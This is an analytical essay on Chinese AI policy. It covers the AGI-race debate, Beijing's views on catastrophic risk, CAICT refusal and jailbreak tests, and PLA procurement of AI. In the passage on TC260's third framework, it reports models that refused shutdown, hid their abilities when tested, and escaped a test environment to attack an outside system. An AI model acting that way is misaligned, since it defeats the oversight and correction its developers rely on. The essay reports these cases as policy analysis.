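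The sceptics' articles are not fully independent of one another. Transformer's article is based largely on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and it also quotes Chan. The articles also rely mostly on public documents, and a secret programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan. China developed its first nuclear weapons in secret. An AGI project based on large models would be harder to hide, because it would need tens of thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity, and engineers whose absence former colleagues would notice. A smaller project using another method would be easier to conceal.

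### Evidence that would separate the two views

Beijing could be expected to subsidise AI, promote robots and fund basic research whether or not it is racing to AGI, so more examples of these will not settle the dispute. The most useful evidence comes from cases where Beijing would have to give up something else to reach AGI early.

China's chip policy is one such case. Chan reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, Beijing limited imports to help China's own chipmakers. This meant accepting less computing power in the short term. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, should have bought every chip it could get.

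This is strong evidence against a short-term race. It is weaker evidence against Johnson's argument, because a government might want to build AGI eventually and to do so on Chinese hardware. Part of the disagreement is about the word "racing". Johnson mostly shows that parts of the Chinese state are interested in AGI, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mostly show that its leaders are not in a hurry.

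| Evidence of a state race to AGI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A target for AGI with a date, a budget and a ministry in charge | The Five-Year Plan has one clause on exploring paths |
| A very large cluster reserved for one state project | The plan orders feasibility studies for ultra-large clusters |
| Leaders putting chips for AI labs ahead of other goals | Beijing limited H200 imports to help Chinese chipmakers |
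| The state merging labs or directing their research | DeepSeek is partly state-owned, but the labs still compete |
| Leaders describing AGI as both near and decisive | The party journal *Qiushi* has warned of an "intelligence explosion" or "burst" |

The *Qiushi* warning of November 2026 may be the most important change of the autumn, because it makes it harder to argue that the idea is foreign to Chinese officials. But a government could respond to such a warning by speeding up or slowing down. The export controls the commerce ministry proposed in October are also ambiguous, since Beijing might want to protect the technologies they cover for their commercial value alone.

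This is good evidence that China's government has some interest in AGI but puts most of its effort into using AI. The claim that it is racing to AGI goes beyond the evidence. So does the reassuring claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the Five-Year Plan and the state's research funding.

### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese founders say openly that they want to build AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot as calling it the only thing worth doing in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described AGI as the company's ultimate goal. Others are less keen. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should concentrate on practical problems.

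These statements are imperfect evidence, because founders also speak to attract investors and staff. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, gave an interview about the path to AGI just before the company went public.

Spending is harder to fake than public statements, and Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. In early 2025, Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. Amazon spent about $78 billion in 2024 alone. Chan puts the combined AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion.

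ChinaTalk's two debaters disagreed about why the gap exists. The Believer thought Chinese companies would build giant clusters if American export controls did not limit their access to advanced chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across many small clusters, because no investor believed in AGI enough to combine them. Both explanations are plausible, so low spending is only moderate evidence of low ambition.

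Chinese scientists and founders also tend to have a different idea of how AGI will arrive. Leading American labs expect AI to become good enough at programming and research to build its own successor, which then builds a better one. Qian describes a slower loop that many Chinese researchers favour:

1. A model takes in images, sound and text, and learns to predict how the physical world will change.
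2. A robot uses the model to choose an action, such as picking up a cup.
3. The robot records what actually happened, and developers use the result to improve the model.

A robot can pick up only a limited number of cups in a day, so this loop runs much more slowly than software that rewrites itself. It also needs fewer advanced chips and more robots, which suits China. Qian suspects that the chip shortage has encouraged Chinese researchers to develop theories of AGI in which chips matter less. But many of them have believed in the approach for years. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University pioneered research on embodied AI in China in the 1980s.

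Some of these ideas have reached the leadership in Beijing, which Qian calls "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". According to Qian, Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session on AI, thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change. Qian also sees the scientists' influence in the Five-Year Plan's support for embodied AI, though China's shrinking workforce gives the government a simpler reason to want robots.

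Qian's most useful warning is against relying on vocabulary. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. American labs would call both early steps towards self-improving AI, but neither MiniMax nor the institute used that term. An analyst who searches Chinese speeches for "AGI" could therefore miss the work that matters most and count a good deal of marketing.

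### How far behind China is

Western estimates of Chinese AI have been wrong in both directions. After the 2017 plan, prominent Americans spoke of a "Sputnik moment", as if China had already taken the lead. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding recalls that many observers made the same mistake with Wu Dao 2.0, a very large Chinese model that drew attention but was soon forgotten. Ding had reviewed 26 Chinese language models and found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match OpenAI's GPT-3. They had also fallen behind on training with human feedback, the method that turned GPT-3's successors into useful chatbots.

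Ding's correction was accurate at the time but soon became outdated. He thought commercial targets held back the best Chinese labs, leading them to copy an approach only after others had proved it. DeepSeek did not fit that description because its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, funded it entirely, so it had no outside investors to satisfy. Its release of the R1 model in January 2025 shocked many Americans who had assumed a comfortable lead. Hannas and colleagues took the episode as proof that the gap was narrower than people had imagined and that the United States had no reliable way to track Chinese progress.

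Chan wrote in 2026 that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on difficult reasoning and agent tasks, probably with far less computing power. Chinese models had also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American models on the market. The leading American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably larger.

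Part of China's progress may come from *distillation*, training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only some of the progress, since Chinese labs have also published real innovations. How much they rely on it matters for forecasts, because a lab that depends on distillation can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to overtake it.

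How much a gap of several months matters depends on the rest of the threat model. It hardly matters to a factory choosing software, but it could decide the outcome under the dominance doctrine. Aschenbrenner thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

### How the race narrative spread

The claim that China has a secret crash programme for AGI is almost as old as the 2017 plan. The *New Yorker*, as recounted by Transformer, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The public record since then does not support Altman's claim. The best-known state project to follow the plan was an "AI megaproject" of about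 $300 million, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic describes as a way of funding dozens of small research projects.

The idea gained influence after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration had already restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, partly because of such concerns. Slowing China's progress towards AGI became a central aim of US AI policy.

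On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI at the top of its annual list of 32 recommendations (MeriTalk). Critics objected that the commission gave almost no evidence that China was itself racing to AGI, and that its report contained basic technical errors. They compared the claim of a race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The proposal was still under discussion the following February, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about it.

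Companies have used the race to argue for many different policies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan, including in its case for training models on copyrighted work. Anthropic has cited the danger of China building powerful AI first as a reason for tighter export controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Companies cite the race in support of opposite policies, which suggests that the race alone is not enough to decide between them.

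Some of these speakers stood to gain a great deal. Shortly after publishing "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The sceptics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded work at two of the think tanks that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's views. Chinese officials have good reason to play down any ambition that might lead to more American export controls.

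A claim that serves the speaker's interests needs closer checking, but it may still be true. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* declaring that "America Must Win the AI War". The company he ran, Scale AI, had large Pentagon contracts. An accompanying letter warned that Chinese AI was advancing fast, and Wang was right about that. DeepSeek had released R1 the day before the advertisement appeared.

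## Whether Beijing takes catastrophic AI risk seriously

Americans also settle many arguments about AI safety by appealing to beliefs about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026), a journalist, describes an argument common in the industry: the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Thompson adds that many people who argue this way first admit they aren't China experts.

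Whether China would slow down depends partly on how its officials see *catastrophic risk*, meaning AI causing deaths on a huge scale. This could happen if people used AI to make weapons, or through loss of control, when nobody can correct or stop a system. Some Western observers think Chinese "AI safety" is only censorship, so Beijing has no interest in such dangers. Others think Chinese leaders now share the fears of Western safety researchers. Both groups can quote officials who seem to agree with them, so the table sorts the evidence by how far it binds anyone to act, with the most binding first.

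| Evidence | What it asks, and of whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures and the test standard | Public chatbots must pass tests, mainly on content and data | The CAC, before release |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Nothing new of companies | Nobody |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Recommends safeguards to developers, providers and users | Nobody directly, though regulators may measure companies against it |
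| Speeches by Xi, article by the state security minister | Give officials a direction | The party, within its own ranks |
| Company commitments (17 firms in 2024, 13 in 2026) | Signatories promise safety measures | No regulator |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Nothing; it links research bodies and talks to foreigners | Nobody |
| Research papers and scholars' proposals | Nothing | Other researchers |

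### The binding rules

The view that Chinese AI governance is about censorship is most accurate for the binding rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of those rules, with privacy, discrimination and work as lesser concerns. Officials have had chances to broaden the rules, but the AI clause that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A guideline on responding to AI emergencies, from about the same time, mentions frontier AI risks only briefly.

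People close to the regulators told Graylin in Shanghai in July 2026 that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Graylin and colleagues report that the leading Chinese labs treat safety as compliance and rarely prioritize loss of control over AI. These are impressions from private conversations around one conference, but they fit the published rules. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum on the same event, says China still places only modest requirements on the large models underlying its AI products.

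Beijing's concerns about AI extend beyond political censorship. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise over two years in fears that AI will cause lasting unemployment. As far as outsiders can tell, senior party officials share those fears and also worry about the public's anxiety. The 2026 rules on AI companions address suicide and children's attachment to chatbots. However, none of these concerns is about catastrophic risk.

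### What TC260 has written about extreme risks

The most detailed official writing on catastrophic risk is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has come out every September since 2024. The second version, published in 2025 with the national computer emergency team, covers nearly thirty risks, including extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and criminals turning open-source models into malicious ones. The suggested remedies include keeping sensitive weapons material out of training data and building in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. An appendix lists human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI.

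Sheehan and Singer considered whether TC260 wrote the framework for foreigners and concluded that its main audience is domestic. The framework has an official English translation, and TC260 connects it with China's diplomacy on AI. But TC260 published it during a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and the main government-linked institutes helped write the second version. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported.

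TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than the earlier versions. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. A box describes cases that a Western safety researcher would recognise: models that refused to shut down, models that hid their abilities after noticing they were being tested, and a model that broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system. The last case is probably the incident that summer in which an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

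The same document makes innovation and development the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Its passage on catastrophic risk proposes only that people "actively study" common norms. TC260 clearly knows the Western literature on loss of control, but it groups the subject with several others that no Western safety institute would call safety. The word *anquan* makes this easier because it means both "safety" and "security".

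The framework is not binding. In a state television interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said that regulators can still judge companies against it. It can also turn into standards quickly. TC260 published a plan for standards four months after the first framework, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the next nine months.

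The CAC already cared about labelling. Work on extreme risks has moved more slowly. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who told its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. According to Concordia AI, the priorities TC260 published in April were grading of applications, companies' security capability, humanlike companions, agents, guardrails and data protection. The list doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, though agents and guardrails come closest to the latter. A 90-page TC260 report on agents identifies 11 threats, most of them near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, according to AI Safety in China. The report also suggests limits on how far an agent may act alone and ways for people to intervene.

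Adding a test for weapons knowledge or deception to the assessment that companies must pass before release would be much better evidence that Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously than a fourth framework. Ng pointed out in 2024 that the CAC could add such a test without building a new system.

### What leaders have said

Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 is the main evidence cited by people who think Beijing shares Western fears. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and it selected the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. But independent readers also thought Xi had said something new. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's forum that it was his first known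 mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had used the term about future technologies in general. A leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me".

Arcesati doubts that Xi meant the same thing that researcher would. Western researchers mostly worry about *alignment*, getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. An essay in the party's theory journal the day before the speech suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on AI. But Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks leaves room for flaws in the models themselves.

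Lu offers a less flattering reason for the change. Chinese leaders could treat the safety of large models as a distant problem while their own models were well behind. Now that those models are close to the best, Beijing needs to address safety if it wants to lead internationally. That motive wouldn't make the concern false, since models nearer the frontier are also more dangerous.

Whatever Xi meant in the speech, he told officials to work on areas including new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but placed no duty on any company. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of models' abilities before release as a result, a prediction that outsiders will be able to check.

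In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI in a magazine run by the CAC. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, his greatest concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, generated text and bots to spread political rumours and divide society. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that he warned of AI exposing weaknesses in critical systems. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), which translates the article, also mentions weapons and espionage.

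Chen's article offers plenty of support for the censorship theory, since he is guarding the party's rule and treats rumours as a security threat, but it also covers malware and weapons, which aren't matters of censorship. It is weak support for the opposite theory too, because the dangers that drew attention come mostly from people, many of them foreign, who use AI against China. Chen opens by calling AI a strategic industry, and he makes innovation "the primary driving force" and security the baseline. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen's ministry doesn't approve chatbots, so other agencies would have to build most of that system.

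Other official texts also cover these risks unevenly. In November 2025 the government's white paper on arms control warned about AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. It was apparently the first central government document to single out that danger, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons don't mention AI-driven risks. The CAC flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks shortly before the third framework appeared, as Concordia AI noted on 10 September.

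Of these texts, *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival expresses the most alarm. Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The claim that loss of control interests Chinese scientists but not Chinese leaders was reasonable a year earlier but is now much harder to defend.

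### Why one think tank ranked loss of control low

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind them. Severe harms that today's systems already cause get high priority. Leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very serious. Loss of control over AGI gets "medium-low" priority, with very high severity but low likelihood in the near term.

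CAICT accepted that the harm would be extreme and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, so this ranking doesn't prove that Beijing is indifferent. CAICT disagrees with worried Western researchers mainly about timing. Even Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who is outspoken about AI risk, said in a December 2025 lecture that truly autonomous AGI was 15 to 20 years away. People who expect it in three years will naturally rank the risk higher.

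CAICT and many Western safety researchers also disagree about how to weigh severity against probability. CAICT rates a very severe harm lower if it is unlikely. The researchers reply that this works for accidents a society can learn from, but that a permanent loss of control can't be corrected afterwards, so preparation has to start while the risk still looks remote. Some Chinese scholars agree. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to let the State Council suspend the development of AI that threatens human existence. Around 40 Chinese and foreign experts went further in a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. However, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

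CAICT may already be revising its view. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these.

### Promises and the bodies that might enforce them

The 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge made it to an industry alliance, not to a regulator. In February 2026 the same alliance got 13 companies to sign commitments on the safety of AI agents. A firm that ignores either set of commitments risks embarrassment, but it won't be fined.

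A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that five of China's ten leading model developers had published safety test results with at least one release in the past year. This gives a rough idea of what companies do when nobody forces them. Half of the developers failed even this generous measure, though they may have run tests and kept the results private. Some companies are doing more. ByteDance, for example, recently set up a new safety department.

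The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing organisations, though it looked like the Chinese AI safety institute foreigners had been asking about when it appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 the association hosted the first main session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction. This makes the association a useful contact for foreign scientists, but it doesn't license or inspect models.

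The Shanghai AI Laboratory has more of the necessary skills, because it trains large models and runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand to see Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its results affect the decisions of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The lab also competes with the companies whose models it might have to evaluate.

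*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, shows how the reassuring misreading arises. It states that the Shanghai laboratory, working with Concordia AI, "requires" tests for extreme risks before release, but the framework the two organisations wrote is voluntary and only recommends such tests. A threat model based on that claim would include a safety check that companies are free to skip.

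### Whether Chinese models refuse dangerous requests

In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when testers used more advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

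These refusal rates are far below the 95 percent that a public chatbot must reach before release, but the tests are not directly comparable, since CAICT's prompts were designed to defeat the safeguards. Still, a company that fails the pre-release test can't open its service, while one that does badly on CAICT's faces no penalty or damage to its reputation. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so customers can't tell which models were dangerous. Companies may be unwilling to take part without anonymity.

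CAICT's first results for 2026 concern agents that run on a user's own device. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that have spent three years preparing for content tests. The published results cover only Chinese systems, so they can't show whether foreign ones would have done better.

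Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from leading Chinese and foreign developers using benchmarks in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It combines scores for dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

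The August result may be less alarming than its headline suggests. The index includes capability, so it can rise steeply as models become more capable, even if their safeguards stay the same. Concordia had also launched a second version of the platform in July, and changing the tests can move the scores. The May finding is more relevant to Beijing's priorities because it separates the safeguards that improved from those that didn't.

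Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety comes through Concordia, a Beijing-based organisation that exists to promote cooperation on AI safety and depends on good relations with Chinese officials, labs and universities. It therefore has reason to notice every sign of concern about AI risk and to phrase its criticism politely. But its newsletter also reports unwelcome findings, including several of those above, which makes it more credible than if it reported only good news.

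The same caution applies to Concordia AI's work on research output, because the results depend on where the compiler draws the line around "frontier safety". For the 2024 edition of its annual report, it collected frontier safety papers published between April 2023 and May 2024 with a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. It found strong work on making models robust and growing interest in tests for power-seeking and for chemical or biological misuse, but less research on how the largest models work inside. Some later papers measure the risk that AI agents copy themselves, and others develop defences against people who retrain a model to do harm. Such a collection is good evidence that many Chinese scientists take these risks seriously, but much weaker evidence that their government does.

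### Two companies that held something back

Tests from 2025 are already a poor guide to what Chinese models can do. PACEbench, a benchmark built by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others, found that none of seven leading models could get past real cyber defences, and concluded that the models posed no significant threat yet. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which found vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel.

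DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the numbers anyone needs to run or modify the model, because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai presented the model as a help to defenders, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company also acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed the model once the weights were public. A delay gives defenders time to fix their software but does not make the model itself any less dangerous.

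Moonshot has also limited the offensive cyber capabilities of its Kimi models, as Concordia AI noted on 29 October. For developers who publish their weights, keeping attack material out of training makes more sense than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. TC260 lists this weakness in its third framework. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, although a determined group could retrain the model on attack material of its own. The second framework also recommends keeping material on weapons of mass destruction out of training. Two companies don't establish a norm, and both may also have wanted to head off restrictions in Washington or Beijing, but their caution is evidence against the view that Chinese labs will always choose capability over safety.

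### Chinese views on slowing down

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow development. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026).

On the Monday, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper good global governance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). TC260 released its third framework, with the warning about self-improving AI, on the same day. The foreign ministry was answering Americans, while TC260 was writing for Chinese regulators and engineers, so it would be a mistake to treat either statement as Beijing's real opinion and the other as cover.

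State media took the foreign ministry's side. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The suspicion is self-serving but has some basis, because Amodei's essay combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind.

Opinion outside government is milder. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, much like their American counterparts. Companies have their own reasons for doubt. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in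 AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability has less reason to fear the process that TC260 warned about.

Beijing's September statements are good evidence that it will refuse a slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls, but they provide little evidence about whether it would accept a mutual, verifiable one, which Washington had not offered. On the day China's foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president.

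## Civilian AI, the Chinese military and autonomous weapons

Z.ai and Moonshot's decisions to hold back hacking abilities would matter much less if the Chinese army could take whatever a lab had built. Senior American officials have said that it can. In 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the same claim a few months later. Both were describing China's policy of military-civil fusion, and both said that Chinese law required companies to share.

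### What military-civil fusion requires

Deng Xiaoping began a forerunner of the policy in 1978, mainly to get state arms factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made the policy a national strategy. Xi wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on the whole economy, and he wants the slow state-owned arms makers to face some competition. Chinese officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals for the defence industry have stayed the same, so a search for the phrase would wrongly suggest they had lost interest.

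*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Washington think tank CNAS, found no Chinese law that obliges companies to take part in military-civil fusion. An amendment to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members, added the policy to a list of seven strategies that also includes reviving the countryside. The investor Peter Thiel had misdescribed it as an amendment to China's constitution that gave the army all research done in the country. The legislature had been working on a military-civil fusion law since at least 2018 but had made little progress, and Chinese experts complained that the policy lacked a legal basis.

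Other laws are vague enough to cover almost anything. The National Security Law of 2015, for example, gives every citizen and enterprise a duty to safeguard national security. Kania and Laskai also accept that the state needs no law to make a company hand over a particular technology. They argue that coercion has limits. Officials can seize an invention, but a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, whose engineers have to keep cooperating for years. The policy therefore relies more on money than on threats.

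Kania and Laskai also think American officials treated military-civil fusion as something China had already achieved, when it was still a goal. Xi kept pressing for fusion because it was going slowly. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles, compared with less than 1 percent in 2010.

Military-civil fusion still carries risks. In an article published a week after the report, CNAS (2021) called concerns about the policy legitimate, because Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the army. It also criticised the first Trump administration for calling TikTok an active participant in military-civil fusion with little evidence of harm. Kania (2023) told a congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*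 that the policy was still a "consequential component" of China's strategy.

### How the army buys AI

For purchases that are not secret, a PLA unit publishes a request, companies bid, and the unit publishes a notice naming the winner and usually the price. The PLA began to open up its purchasing in this way in 2015, but it still buys most major weapons from state-owned companies, often without competition. Winning a small public contract can also lead to invitations to bid for work that the PLA does not advertise, which can make the contract worth more than its price.

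Private companies can spend years and up to 1 million yuan (about $141,000) obtaining licences for defence work. In 2016 only about 1,000 private companies held the certificate required for advanced weapons work, though many other military contracts don't need it. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences when Kania and Laskai wrote, which ruled out many of China's best-known technology firms unless officials made an exception.

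The Chinese army's published requests for technology include systems that recognise people by their face or walk, software that recovers deleted data, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026). CSET thinks the requests are so explicit because the army wants to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. The army would have less reason to advertise if it could order any lab to hand over its work.

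### What the contract notices show

Since 2021 researchers have had much better evidence about who supplies the army. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two. The study looks most closely at these repeat winners:

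| | State-owned companies | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat winners | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Total value, where disclosed | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average contract | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Top winner | China Electronics Technology Group (90 contracts) | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92) | iFlytek Digital (20) |

A *nontraditional vendor* here is a company that reports no state ownership on its website. Such companies made up 72 percent of the repeat winners but received only about a quarter of the money. Most are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. On average, each won roughly $415,000 in disclosed contracts over the two years.

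Some companies outside the state sector do serious military work. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former fighter-jet designer, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. It was one of the first such companies known to have supplied a complete military system. Civilian universities also won contracts. East China Normal University, which an Australian database of Chinese universities rated "low risk", won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

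The 72 percent figure describes the army's suppliers, not China's technology companies, so it does not prove that Pence was right. Private companies could make up most of the suppliers even if very few of them supply the army. The 2 percent estimate and the CSET figure are therefore compatible, although they come from different years and the share of companies doing defence work has probably grown.

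The notices have other limits, most of which McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. They leave out secret contracts, so they understate what the army buys by an unknown amount, and the disclosed contracts may not be typical of the rest. The disclosed contracts add up to $535.5 million over two years, while estimates put China's military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year. Relying on what companies say about themselves also makes some look more independent than they are. iFlytek Digital counts as nontraditional, but until 2021 it belonged to the partly state-owned iFlytek, and iFlytek executives were among its new owners.

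The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the study gives the increase as 16 percent). This could mean that the army was buying more AI, publishing more of its purchases, or labeling more of them as AI.

### A legal power, a contract and a download

Claims that a Chinese AI company "works with the military" can refer to three very different situations. The state may have the power to make the company help, the company may have signed a contract, or soldiers may be using a model that anyone can download.

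The Chinese state can compel practically every company in China, so that power isn't evidence that DeepSeek is more involved with the military than a maker of homework apps. A contract is much better evidence because it shows that a particular company agreed to do a particular job, but it doesn't show that the product works or that any unit has put it into service.

A military can download an open model without any agreement with its developer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model to analyse military intelligence. Meta said its terms prohibited this. Few people would conclude from the episode that Meta was a Chinese military contractor, but many conclude that DeepSeek is one when its name appears in a military tender.

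DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other companies can build its models into military systems without its permission. 100 Trust, a private firm from Taiyuan, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for this kind of work. (The PLA has also banned the firm from bidding for a year because it submitted false documents.) These contracts are good evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, but they don't show whether DeepSeek helped.

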